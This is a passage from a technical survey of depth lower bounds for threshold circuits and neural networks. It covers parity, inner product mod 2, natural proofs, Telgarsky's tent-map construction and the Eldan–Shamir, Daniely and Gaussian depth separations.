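A depth-2 threshold circuit can compute the parity of n bits with about n gates, using the alternating sum described earlier. It needs far fewer if it may sometimes be wrong. Kane and Williams (2015) point out in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds* that nearly all inputs have close to n/2 ones, so a circuit that tests only for counts near n/2 is right on 99% of inputs with a number of gates proportional to √n. For a million bits, about 2,600 tests are enough. They also prove that no depth-2 threshold circuit can do this with substantially fewer gates. Extra layers reduce the number of gates needed for exact parity. According to *New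 Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), Siu, Roychowdhury and Kailath showed in the 1990s that at a fixed depth d, with weights at most polynomial in n, parity takes roughly n^(1/(d−1)) gates. Ignoring constants, a million bits take a million gates at depth 2 and a thousand at depth 3.

Parity is one of many functions that small threshold circuits can compute in a few layers. Yao, and later Beigel and Tarui, proved that three layers of threshold gates with small weights can replace any constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, even one with gates that count modulo a fixed number. *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* (2017) gives the size as quasi-polynomial, or 2 raised to a constant power of log n. Sipser functions therefore have three-layer threshold circuits of quasi-polynomial size, although circuits of AND and OR gates for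 them need exponentially many gates if they have one layer too few.

### Inner product modulo 2

Some functions remain hard for a scored checklist to compute. One is inner product modulo 2, which takes two strings of n bits, x and y, and outputs 1 if the number of positions where both have a 1 is odd. For example, if x records which of 100 parts a machine uses and y records which of the 100 failed a test, the function outputs 1 when an odd number of the parts in use failed.

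A depth-3 threshold circuit computes the inner product mod 2 of two n-bit strings with 2n + 1 gates. In the first layer, n gates each check whether both bits in a pair are 1, and the other two layers compute the parity of the results. For 100 pairs, this takes 201 gates, all with weights of 1 or −1.

In 1987 Hajnal, Maass, Pudlák, Szegedy and Turán proved that a depth-2 threshold circuit for this function needs 2^Ω(n) gates if its weights are integers of at most polynomial size. The journal version appeared in 1993. They showed that a small circuit of this kind must contain at least one first-layer gate whose output is noticeably correlated with the function's value, and that no such gate exists for this function.

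Suppose the output gate gives item i an integer weight w_i and has threshold t. The score is at least t on every input where the right answer is 1, and at most t − 1 on every input where it is 0. The average score is therefore at least 1 higher on answer-1 inputs than on answer-0 inputs. This difference equals the sum of all the w_i·δ_i, where δ_i is the fraction of answer-1 inputs on which item i outputs 1, minus the same fraction for answer-0 inputs. If the absolute values of the weights add up to W, some item must therefore have |δ_i| ≥ 1/W. Complexity theorists call this the discriminator lemma.

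To see why every δ_i is tiny, we can use a table with a row for each x and a column for each y, containing +1 where the count is even and −1 where it is odd. Any two different rows agree in exactly half of the columns, because flipping a bit of y at a position where the two x's differ changes whether the rows agree. Any set A of rows and set B of columns cross in a block of entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the block's total is at most |B| times the sum, over all 2^n columns, of the squared total of the column's entries in A. When we multiply out those squares, the products of different rows cancel, which leaves |A|·2^n. The block's total is thus at most √(|A|·|B|·2^n) in absolute value, and so at most 2^(3n/2). Since the table has 2^(2n) entries, the numbers of +1s and −1s in any block differ by at most a fraction 2^(−n/2) of the table's entries.

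An item outputs 1 when a·x + b·y reaches its threshold, where a and b are its weights. If the weights are 0, 1 or −1, then a·x has at most n + 1 possible values. For each value, the inputs that the item accepts form a block, made up of the rows with that value of a·x and the columns where b·y is large enough. The accepted inputs therefore form at most n + 1 blocks, and δ_i is at most about 2(n + 1)·2^(−n/2). Combining this with the lemma gives

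W ≥ 2^(n/2) / (2(n + 1)).

For 100 pairs, W is more than five trillion, so a checklist whose items each count for one point up or down needs more than five trillion items to compute the same function as a depth-3 circuit with 201 gates. For 20 pairs, the formula gives a lower bound of only 24 items. The depth-3 circuit has 41 gates at that size, so the bound doesn't show that the checklist must be larger. Allowing weights up to some polynomial in n weakens the bound only by a polynomial factor.

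The averaging step assumes that the checklist is right on every input. If the checklist is wrong on a few inputs, their scores could be off by as much as W, which would be enough to cancel the difference of 1.

### How large the weights may be

Limiting the weights restricts what a single threshold gate can compute. One gate can compare two 100-bit numbers if its weights are powers of two up to 2^99. Håstad showed in 1994 that some threshold gates with n inputs need weights of about 2^(n log n), and no gate needs larger ones.

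The exponential bound for inner product still holds when only one of the two layers has small weights. Nisan proved this in the early 1990s for circuits in which the output gate has small weights and the first-layer gates can have arbitrary weights. If one person knows x and another knows y, they can evaluate a first-layer gate by comparing a·x with the threshold minus b·y, which takes only a few random checks even when the numbers are very long. No exchange this short lets them predict the inner product noticeably better than chance, so every δ_i is again tiny.

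In 2001, Forster and colleagues covered the opposite case, where the items have small weights and the output has arbitrary ones. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, 2026) explains why small weights in the items allow such bounds. Write an item's outputs as a table with a row for each x and a column for each y. If the item's weights are all 0, 1 or −1, its table has at most n + 1 different rows, and so has rank at most n + 1. With s items, the table of final scores minus the threshold has rank at most s(n + 1) + 1, whatever the output weights are. But Forster proved that any table whose signs match the inner product everywhere has rank at least 2^(n/2). For 100 pairs, the checklist must therefore have at least eleven trillion items.

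Neither method works when both layers may have large weights. Chattopadhyay and Mande showed that such circuits are stronger by finding a function that they can compute with polynomially many gates, but that needs 2^Ω(n^(1/4)) gates if the bottom layer's weights must be small. However, Goldmann, Håstad and Razborov proved in 1992 that three-layer circuits with small weights can efficiently simulate any two-layer circuit with large weights, so large weights replace at most one layer.

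For inner product itself, the best known lower bound at depth 2 with unrestricted weights is only proportional to n. Kane and Williams proved the first faster-growing bound for an explicit function, about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires, where a wire is a connection into a gate. Their bound is for Andreev's function, which uses half of its n input bits as a table of possible outputs. The other half is divided into about log n groups, and the parities of these groups give the output's position in the table.

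The proof fixes input bits at random, as the switching lemma does, but leaves one random bit free in each group. A threshold gate then usually becomes constant, because a weighted sum of many random bits rarely lands close enough to the threshold for the few free bits to matter. For example, if a majority gate has a million input bits and 20 are free, those 20 can decide its output less than 2% of the time. In general, only a fraction O(log n/√n) of the gates survive. The table now holds random answers, so the surviving circuit computes a random function of about log n bits. Kane and Williams show by counting circuits that nearly all such functions need Ω(n/log² n) gates at depth 2. The original circuit must have been larger by a factor of √n/log n, so it needs Ω(n^1.5/log³ n) gates.

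Ignoring constants, this bound exceeds n only for inputs longer than about 600 million bits. It is far from exponential, and no exponential bound is possible for Andreev's function, because Kane and Williams construct a depth-2 circuit for it with O(n³/log n) gates. They also construct a depth-3 circuit with O(n) gates, so flattening that circuit to depth 2 increases the gate count at most polynomially. Using a variant of the function that first encodes the table in an error-correcting code, they also prove the n^1.5 bound for depth-3 circuits with small weights, which is still the best bound at depth 3.

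Later bounds at depth 2 are larger but concern much less explicit functions. These functions are in the class E^NP, which means a program can compute them in time 2^O(n) if it can also call a solver for NP problems. In 2016 Tamaki, and independently Alman, Chan and Williams, proved that some function in this class needs n^(2−ε) gates for any ε > 0. In *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) raised the exponent to 2.5 − ε.

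These proofs use Ryan Williams's method for deriving lower bounds from algorithms that analyse circuits. If a program can take any circuit of a given kind and estimate, somewhat faster than by trying all 2^n inputs, what fraction of inputs it accepts, then some function in a large class has no circuit of that kind. The algorithm of Chen and colleagues keeps a few input bits free and tries every setting of the others. Most settings leave fewer than n² gates undecided, by the random-fixing argument of Kane and Williams. The remaining circuits vary with the setting but fall into relatively few types, so the algorithm can prepare a table of answers for each type in advance.

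Nag proved in August 2026 that a function in E^NP needs nearly n³ wires, even if the circuit only has to be correct slightly more often than random guessing would be. Because one gate can have n wires, this guarantees only about n² gates, so neither this bound nor that of Chen and colleagues implies the other. In November, *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (2026) applied Williams's method to a new algorithm, found by Anthropic's model Claude, for counting the solutions of logical formulas. The resulting bounds hold for circuits of any depth, but only a limited number of gates in each circuit may compute arbitrary symmetric functions.

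| Weights of the items | Weights of the output gate | Gates that some function needs at depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 2^Ω(n), for inner product |
| Any | Small | 2^Ω(n), for inner product |
| Small | Any | 2^Ω(n), for inner product |
| Any | Any | About n^1.5 for Andreev's function (Kane and Williams); n^(2.5−ε) for a function in E^NP (Chen and colleagues) |

### Sigmoid units

A threshold gate outputs a single bit, whereas a unit in a neural network outputs a real number. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, from November 2026, examines how much this matters for networks of sigmoid units that take bits as input and give a yes-or-no output.

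The 1987 exponential bound for inner product also applies to depth-2 sigmoid networks, provided that the weights are polynomial in n and the outputs for "yes" and "no" differ by a noticeable margin. Under these conditions, a threshold circuit of the same depth can replace the network with only a polynomial increase in size. At depth 3, that increase would outweigh a bound as small as n^1.5, so the paper reworks the proof of Kane and Williams. When most of its inputs are fixed, a sigmoid unit usually comes close to a low-degree polynomial rather than becoming constant. The next layer adds these polynomials into a single polynomial of the same degree, so there are still few enough possible circuits for the counting argument to work. This again gives a bound of about n^1.5 gates and n^2.5 wires for an explicit function.

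Networks whose units output real numbers can use fewer wires than threshold circuits. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Saks proved that a threshold circuit of depth d needs n^(1+exp(−d)) wires to compute parity, and *Quantified Derandomization of Linear Threshold Circuits* (2017) notes that this bound is essentially the best possible. A depth-3 sigmoid network needs only O(n) wires. One unit reads all n bits and outputs the sigmoid of the fraction that are 1. Each unit in the next layer can then test the count by reading this one number instead of all the bits. The same design works for every symmetric function.

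With unlimited weights and no required margin, sigmoid networks can also compute inner product with O(√(n log n)) units, while threshold circuits of any depth need a number proportional to n. The construction packs blocks of bits into large numbers, multiplies them approximately with a few sigmoid units, and reads the answer from one binary digit of the total. It doesn't help with flattening, because the number of layers grows with n. It also stores many bits in the digits of a single value, so a person checking the network would have to track that value with exponential precision.

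### The natural proofs barrier

No one has proved that an explicit function needs more than polynomial size at depth 3, even with small weights. At depth 4 and above, a known obstacle makes such a proof difficult. Razborov and Rudich showed in the 1990s that a large family of arguments, called natural proofs, cannot succeed against any class of circuits powerful enough for cryptography.

A natural proof uses a property that the hard function has and that no function with small circuits has. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, list two further conditions. A noticeable fraction of all functions must have the property, and a program must be able to test for it in time polynomial in 2^n, the length of the function's full table of outputs. The switching lemma leads to such a proof, in which the property is that fixing all but a certain number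 of the function's input bits never makes it constant. Functions with small constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates lack this property, almost all functions have it, and a program can check every way of fixing the bits within the time limit.

Such a property could also break codes. A pseudorandom function is one that a small circuit can compute with a secret key, but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. If small circuits of a certain depth could compute pseudorandom functions, these functions would never have the property, whereas truly random functions would have it fairly often, so testing for the property would tell the two apart. The test takes time exponential in n, but cryptographers expect pseudorandom functions with long enough keys to withstand even attacks of that length. If they do, no natural proof works against those circuits.

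The barrier begins at depth 4 because Naor and Reingold, and Krause and Lucks, constructed candidate pseudorandom functions that depth-4 threshold circuits can compute with polynomial width and weights. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) extends the barrier to ReLU networks and points out that no such obstacle is known at depth 3. Even so, as of late 2026 nobody has found a function that polynomial-size threshold circuits can compute at some larger constant depth but not at depth 3.

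Krishnan and Mossel separated all depths for ReLU networks on n input bits, but only by requiring an exact real number as the output. Each input bit determines whether a particular prime is included, and the network must output the square root of the product of the included primes. A network with n + 1 layers of constant width can do this. The 2^n possible outputs are linearly independent over the rational numbers, meaning that no combination of them with rational coefficients, not all zero, adds up to 0. Every output of a network with depth d and width w is a sum of rational multiples of O(w^d) fixed numbers, one for each path through the network, so w^d must be Ω(2^n). The separation disappears if the output only has to be correct to polynomially many binary digits, because a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can compute that many.

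For functions with yes-or-no outputs, it is not known whether polynomial-size threshold circuits of constant depth (the class TC⁰) can compute everything that polynomial-size trees of two-input gates can (the class NC¹). Allender and Koucký showed in 2010 that a seemingly modest bound would separate the two classes, namely that a suitable function in NC¹ needs more than n^1.1 threshold gates at every constant depth. Even less is known about depth 2. No one has ruled out that every function with a polynomial-size circuit of any depth also has a polynomial-size threshold circuit of depth 2, as long as the weights in both layers can be large.

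## Functions built by repeated folding, 2011 to 2026

Researchers have proved that ReLU networks sometimes need many layers when the input is a real number. The proofs count how often a function's graph bends. No one has shown that any function needs more than three layers of threshold gates.

This work grew out of a dispute about learning methods. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) argued against kernel machines, which were then popular. A kernel machine compares the input with stored examples and adds up the weighted matches, so it is a flat list of templates. Bengio and LeCun expected tasks such as vision to need far too many templates, because the correct output changes direction so often as the input varies.

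One of their examples was adding two N-bit numbers. Carrying from digit to digit takes about N steps and N components, whereas a two-layer circuit can need on the order of 2^N terms. They concluded that most functions with a compact deep form have no compact shallow one. Their main evidence was Håstad's theorem, which shows this for some functions but not for most.

### Multiplying out brackets

In 2011 Delalleau and Bengio, in *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks*, proved a separation for networks whose units either multiply their inputs or add them with positive weights. Their function alternates the two operations in pairs. With 16 inputs and all weights equal to 1, it is

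(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄)(x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (x₉x₁₀ + x₁₁x₁₂)(x₁₃x₁₄ + x₁₅x₁₆).

The deep network computes this as written, with 15 units. A network with one hidden layer has to multiply out the brackets and use a separate hidden unit for each product. This example has only eight products, so the flat network is smaller. But each further layer of multiplication squares the number of products, and each further layer of addition doubles it. For n inputs, the deep network has n − 1 units and the flat one needs at least 2^(√n − 1) hidden units. With 256 inputs, the deep network has 255 units and the flat one at least 32,768. With 1,024 inputs, the deep network has 1,023 and the flat one at least about two billion.

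The proof resembles the one for parity's list of patterns. Each hidden unit supplies one product of variables, and no product can replace another. Positive weights prevent unwanted products from cancelling, which rules out other shallow arrangements. As with Sipser functions, the growth comes from losing the alternation of operations, not shared results. The theorem covers only exact computation by sums and products, and leaves open whether a shallow network of ordinary units could do better.

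### Counting linear regions

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of a boundary, so a ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes one linear formula on each. Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio compared the number of regions in deep and shallow networks in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013). Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues then proved a stronger bound on the number of regions in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014).

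Each unit in a single hidden layer contributes one boundary, which is a point if the input is one number and a straight line if the input is two numbers. N units therefore divide a line into at most N + 1 pieces and a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N−1)/2, so 40 units divide a plane into at most 821 pieces.

A deep network can create more regions by folding. Taking the absolute values of two coordinates maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one, like folding a sheet of paper twice. Any pattern that later layers produce in that quadrant then appears in all four. In the construction of Montúfar and colleagues, a layer of four units with two inputs folds the plane this way, which multiplies the number of copies by four. If the 40 units form ten layers of four, the first nine make 4^9 copies and the last divides each copy into 11 regions, for a total of 2,883,584.

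These counts are maxima over all possible weights. Hanin and Rolnick later bounded the average count, according to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). A function with a large count isn't necessarily hard to approximate, because a graph with a million tiny bends can lie very close to a straight line. A lower bound on approximation requires a function whose bends are all large.

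### The tent map

Such a function appears in a short proof by Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts from the tent map t, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. On this interval, two ReLUs are enough to compute it:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Applying t to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) rises from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces one complete tent. It traces another as x goes from ½ to 1 and t(x) falls back to 0. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so k applications give 2^(k−1) tents, or 2^k linear pieces, each spanning the full height from 0 to 1.

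Each fold takes one hidden layer of two units, because the next layer can absorb the weighted sum of their outputs into its own weighted sums. Twenty folds therefore take 40 units in 20 hidden layers and produce 1,048,576 linear pieces. A network with one hidden layer can bend its output at most once per unit, so it needs at least 1,048,575 units to match this function exactly. Telgarsky's construction uses 2k layers for k folds because it applies another ReLU to each tent map to keep the output at 0 outside the interval.

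Two rules bound the number of pieces at other depths. If f has r pieces and g has s, their sum has at most r + s, because it bends only where one of them does. Applying f to the output of g gives at most r·s pieces, because each piece of g can cross every piece of f. A ReLU has two pieces, so it at most doubles the number in its input. Applying these rules layer by layer shows that a network with l hidden layers of m units each has at most (2m)^l pieces, so adding units increases the base and adding layers increases the exponent.

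The rules also apply to networks with between one and 20 hidden layers. A layer can perform several folds at once if it has one unit for each resulting piece, so two layers of 1,024 units can perform all 20 folds, ten in each layer. The table gives the totals for computing the 20-fold function exactly.

| Hidden layers | Folds per layer | Units that suffice | Units needed, by counting pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
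| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,575 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,048 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 5 | 128 | 64 |
| 10 | 2 | 40 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | 20 |

As with the parity of 100 bits, almost all of the increase comes from the last flattening step, here from two hidden layers to one.

### From missing pieces to errors

To show that a shallow network cannot even approximate the function, Telgarsky takes 2^k evenly spaced points and labels them alternately 0 and 1. The deep network classifies every point correctly. Suppose a shallow network has p linear pieces and predicts 1 wherever its output is at least ½, and 0 elsewhere. Its output crosses ½ fewer than 2p times, so the line splits into at most 2p intervals on which its prediction is constant. The intervals with only one or two points contain at most 4p points in total. In each interval with three or more points, the labels alternate but the prediction does not change,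 so the network misclassifies at least a third of the points. The shallow network therefore misclassifies at least (2^k − 4p)/3 points overall.

For k = 20, a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units gets more than 30% of the points wrong. The general theorem is that a network with l layers of at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) units each gets at least a sixth of the points wrong. For k = 20, the theorem applies to a single layer of up to 65,536 units, or two layers of up to 181 units each.

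The theorem that researchers usually cite comes from a longer paper, *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016). For any whole number k ≥ 1 and any input dimension d, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units can compute, but every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units approximates with an average error of at least 1/64 over the unit cube. The function folds the first coordinate k³ + 4 times and ignores the others. For comparison, a network that always outputs ½ has an average error of ¼.

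The proof divides the first coordinate into the intervals between the target's crossings of ½. The shallow network crosses ½ so much less often that, throughout at least a quarter of these intervals, it stays on the opposite side of ½ from the target. Its error there is at least the target's distance from ½, and adding up these distances gives the lower bound on the error.

The deep network has fewer units than the theorem allows the shallow network only when k is at least 13. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units and the shallow network is allowed 1,024. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units in 16,008 layers, and the shallow network is allowed 1,048,576 units in 20 layers. The powers of k are this high because the theorem also covers units that compute maxima, thresholds and polynomials. Zhao gives a version only for ReLU networks, in which a network with depth and size proportional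 to L² computes a function that no network with L layers and 2^L units can approximate to within 1/32.

Arora and colleagues strengthened the result in another way in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016). They moved the bends of the tents, which gave a continuous family of hard functions for each k instead of a single one. For depths k³ and k, their method raises the lower bound on the shallower network's size from about 2^k to 2^Ω(k²), according to *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021). All these theorems compare a network with a much deeper one. Separating two fixed depths, such as four and five, took different methods.

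### Why decision trees do worse

Telgarsky proved a stronger bound for boosted decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, each comparing a weighted sum of the raw inputs with a threshold, and then outputs a number. Boosting adds up the weighted outputs of many trees. A person can follow any case through such a model by working through its tests, so it is an obvious form for writing out what a network computes as explicit rules.

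For the same target function, any sum of trees with at most 2^(k³) nodes in total has an average error of at least 1/64. At k = 3, the deep network has 93 units, while a sum of trees with 134 million nodes still has an average error of at least 1/64.

Along any straight line through the input space, a tree with N nodes gives at most N constant pieces, and a sum of trees gives at most the total of their pieces. A branch may contain 50 tests, but each uses the raw input, so none folds the input for the tests below it. A sum of trees therefore behaves like a flat list, however long its branches are.

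The same function can be written as a very short list with references. Telgarsky points out that a recurrent network, which applies the same few units repeatedly, can compute the function with three distinct units. A person could check one fold and count the repetitions.

Writing the computation as a tree makes it much longer, because both ReLUs in each fold use the previous result, which must be computed separately for each. Twenty folds take 2,097,150 units. A unit that computes absolute values avoids this duplication, since t(x) = 1 − |2x − 1| uses x only once. The increase in length therefore depends on which operations a single unit can perform.

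### How fine the detail is

The k-fold function has a slope of exactly 2^k, as Telgarsky notes. After 20 folds, changing the input by about one part in a million can move the output from 0 to 1. The staircase construction needs only about ρ/ε units to approximate a function of a single number with slope ρ to accuracy ε, so any function of a single number that needs exponentially many units at a fixed accuracy must be exponentially steep.

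In the 2016 theorem, the slope at k = 20 is 2^8004. A standard double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, so over most of the interval a computer could not store two inputs close enough together to fall on neighbouring tents.

The hardness also depends on how the network receives its input. In binary, doubling a number between 0 and 1 moves its digits one place to the left, and the falling side of the tent also swaps 0s and 1s. After k folds, the output is therefore above ½ exactly when digits k and k + 1 of the original number differ, except where it equals ½. For the labelled points, the right answer is the last of the k digits. Someone who receives the digits separately can read off the answer, but a flat network that receives them as one real number needs a huge number of units to extract it. The tent map example is thus proof that folding saves units, but it is a poor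 model of judgments based on many separate facts.

Depth does not help with arbitrary fine detail either. Telgarsky also proved that, for most random labellings of roughly k⁹ points, networks of about k³ layers and units get at least a quarter of the labels wrong whatever their weights. They can fit the alternating labels on exponentially many points only because the pattern repeats.

### Exact products of bits

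When the inputs are separate bits, no digits are hidden in a real number, and folding a single coordinate achieves nothing. The product function of Krishnan and Mossel, which outputs the square root of a product of primes selected by the input bits, gives a separation in that setting. The deep network keeps a running product a, starting at 1. For each bit x and its prime p, it replaces a with

ReLU(a − M·x) + ReLU(√p·a − M·(1 − x)),

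where M is at least as large as any product that can occur. If x is 0, the second term vanishes and a stays the same. If x is 1, the first term vanishes and the network multiplies a by √p. For the primes 2, 3 and 5 and the input 101, the running product is √2, then √2 again, then √10.

The lower bound w^d = Ω(2^n) comes from counting paths through a network, whereas Telgarsky counts linear pieces. For 100 bits, ignoring constants, it requires a width of about 10^15 at depth 2, 1,024 at depth 10 and 4 at depth 50. At depth n, one less than the depth of the network above, the required width is a constant. Safran points out that the bound therefore does not separate any two fixed depths.

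The bound also holds only for exact output. A small threshold circuit can compute polynomially many digits of the product by looking up the logarithm of each factor, adding the logarithms and converting the total back with a truncated series. Unlike Telgarsky's function, which is hard because of very small differences in the input, the product function is hard because of output digits that nobody would normally need.

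Krishnan and Mossel also explain why a similar theorem for yes-or-no answers would be difficult to prove. When z is a whole number, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) equals 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, so two ReLUs can replace a threshold gate. If polynomial-size ReLU networks could not compute some explicit yes-or-no function at any constant depth, even with weights of polynomially many digits, that function would lie outside TC0. No one has proved this of any explicit function. They propose looking next for a function that differs from the output of every small shallow network by enough to be detected with polynomially many digits.

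## Three layers against two, 2015 to 2026

Telgarsky's theorem compares a network with a much deeper one. Eldan and Shamir's 2015 theorem separates depth 3 from depth 2. Its proof relies on having many inputs, whereas Telgarsky's folds a single input.

### Distance from the origin

A function is radial if it depends only on the input's distance from the origin. Eldan and Shamir's target function is very nearly radial. As an example of a radial function, an inspector might measure how far 100 dimensions of a machine part deviate from their specification, then judge the part only by the sum of the squared deviations.

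A depth-3 network can compute this easily. Its first hidden layer approximates the square of each deviation with a curve made of short straight pieces, much as the staircase construction does. Adding these approximations gives the squared distance, and the second hidden layer applies a function of one variable to it in the same way.

The output of a unit in a depth-2 network depends on only one weighted sum of the deviations. It can change as the input moves in one direction, but it stays constant as the input moves at right angles to that direction. This is called a ridge function, and a depth-2 network computes a sum of them. A radial function varies the same way in every direction from its center, so a sum of ridge functions seems a poor way to build one.

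### Lines and tubes

Eldan and Shamir made this intuition precise with the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves. Each wave corresponds to a point whose direction and distance from the origin are the wave's direction and frequency. A ridge function contains only waves in its own direction, so its transform lies on a line through the origin. The transform of a network with k units lies on k such lines.

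Eldan and Shamir chose an input distribution that turns the lines into tubes. Its probability density is φ², where the Fourier transform of φ is 1 inside a ball of volume 1 around the origin and 0 outside it. If f is the network and g the target, the mean squared error is the total squared difference between fφ and gφ, and taking the Fourier transform does not change this total. Multiplying f by φ thickens each line into a tube with the radius of the ball, which is between √d/5 and √d/2. On a large enough sphere around the origin, k tubes cover only about k·e^(−d) of the surface. The Fourier transform of a radial target is spread evenly over the sphere, so unless k is exponentially large, almost all of the target's high-frequency part lies outside the tubes and counts as error.

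The target therefore needs a substantial high-frequency part. Eldan and Shamir built it from about d² thin shells around the origin, adding some and subtracting others. A thin shell has sharp edges, which only high frequencies can produce, but the high frequencies of different shells might cancel. With random signs, the cross terms between shells average to zero, so some choice of signs keeps enough of the high frequencies, though the proof doesn't identify which.

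The lower bound assumes almost nothing about the units except that each is a ridge function, meaning a function of a weighted sum of the inputs. It therefore needs no limit on the weights, and it holds even if each unit has its own activation function designed for this target. The same bound applies to the length of a flat list of arbitrary scoring curves, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. The input distribution is less natural because it has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an input beyond a given distance falls only polynomially with the distance.

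### A shorter proof and a simpler target

Amit Daniely gave a much shorter proof, for bounded inputs, in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (2017). The input is a pair of points x and x′, each drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is sin(πd³ x·x′). A depth-2 network with weights up to 2^d needs 2^Ω(d log d) units to approximate the target, while a depth-3 network of width 16πd⁵/ε can approximate it to within ε. More generally, a depth-2 network of polynomial size with the same bound on its weights cannot approximate g(x·x′) if no polynomial of low degree approximates g.

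The sine meets that condition. For d = 20, it completes 8,000 cycles as x·x′ goes from −1 to 1. Daniely's theorem needs a limit on the weights because the proof shows only that each unit has a tiny correlation with the target. Without one, a few units with enormous outputs that nearly cancel might still add up to a good approximation.

Few judgments oscillate like this. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2016) studied a more ordinary target, a function that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. This is the inspector's rule with a fixed limit on the sum of squared deviations. A depth-3 network with width proportional to d²/δ achieves a mean squared error of δ. They also trained such a network successfully. They proved that for some input distribution, every depth-2 network of less than exponential width has a mean squared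 error of at least c/d⁴, for a constant c.

The proof reuses Eldan and Shamir's target. Each thin shell is the difference between two balls, so the target is a sum of about d² such differences. If small depth-2 networks could approximate every ball with mean squared error ε, placing those networks side by side would give a depth-2 network for the whole target. The root-mean-square errors would add up to at most about d²√ε. This total cannot be below a constant, so ε must be at least of order 1/d⁴.

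For 100 measurements, 1/d⁴ is one hundred-millionth. The theorem leaves room for a short flat list that misjudges only a tiny fraction of parts.

Safran and Shamir also considered the sum of absolute deviations. A depth-3 network computes the function max(0, |x₁| + … + |x_d| − 1) exactly, with 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Their lower bound for depth 2 grows only in proportion to 1/ε, up to an exponential limit. A depth-2 ReLU network can bend only along hyperplanes, one for each unit, whereas this function bends along the surface of a body with 2^d faces. Each hyperplane is close to only a small part of that surface, so approximating the surface accurately takes many units.

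### The Gaussian proof of 2026

Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, adapted Daniely's argument to a more familiar distribution. The d inputs are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and the target is

F(x) = sin(4π√d ‖x‖²),

where ‖x‖² is the squared distance from the origin. For 100 inputs, ‖x‖² is usually between about 86 and 114, and the sine completes a cycle each time it changes by 0.05.

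Under this distribution, any function with a finite mean square splits into uncorrelated pieces of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, built from Hermite polynomials. The mean squares of the pieces add up to the mean square of the function. The proof shows that a constant share of the target's mean square comes from pieces of degree d or more, and that a single unit has almost no correlation with those pieces.

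The proof of the first claim compares sign changes. Because the target is radial, its pieces of degree below d add up to a polynomial in ‖x‖² of degree less than d/2, which can change sign fewer than d/2 times. As ‖x‖² goes from d − √d to d + √d, the sine passes through about 8d half-cycles with alternating signs. The polynomial has the wrong sign on more than 40% of them, and its error there is at least the sine's absolute value. Therefore, no such polynomial can account for nearly all of the target. Telgarsky's proof compares crossings of ½ in much the same way.

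The second claim uses rotations. Rotating the input leaves the target unchanged, so the target's correlation with a unit equals its correlation with the unit's average over all rotations. Averaging removes the unit's pieces of odd degree completely. For even n, it multiplies the mean square of the degree-n piece by

K_n = (1·3·5···(n−1)) / (d(d+2)(d+4)···(d+n−2)).

This factor is the average nth power of one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere. Such a coordinate is typically about 1/√d, so its high powers are tiny. With six inputs and degree 6, the factor is 15/480, or 1/32, and it shrinks further as the degree rises.

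Now suppose r units, with their output weights included, each have a root-mean-square size of at most M. Let A² be the part of the target's mean square in degrees d and above. Expanding the square shows that the mean squared error is at least

A² − 2rMA√K_d.

If the error is at most A²/2, r must be at least A/(4M√K_d). Bortolotto and colleagues bound K_d by 2^(−d/2), which gives a width of at least c·2^(d/4)/(4M) for a constant c. When n = d, the product for K_n is exactly 2^(1−d), so the same argument gives a lower bound of order 2^(d/2).

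The difference between the two estimates matters at moderate sizes. If no weight exceeds a constant times d, the published bound is of order 2^(d/4)/d². Ignoring constants, that is about 3,400 units for 100 inputs, while the depth-3 network in the paper has width d^(7/2), or ten million. Using the exact value of K_100 raises the lower bound to about 80 billion units. With the constants in the proof, however, these bounds apply only to mean squared errors below about 0.003, whereas a network that always outputs 0 has an error of about 0.5.

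Bortolotto and colleagues verified all their theorems and lemmas in Lean, with help from the language models Claude Fable and GPT Sol.

### What is being separated?

Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, asked whether the number of inputs, d, was really what made the target functions hard for depth-2 networks to approximate. In every exponential separation of depth 3 from depth 2 then known for real-valued inputs, at least one of three other quantities had to grow with d: the target's slope, the size of the input region, or the accuracy required. Any of these might have made the function hard. Rescaling can reduce the slope by enlarging the input region or by requiring stricter accuracy, since dividing the target by its slope also divides the error, but it can't keep all three fixed as d grows.

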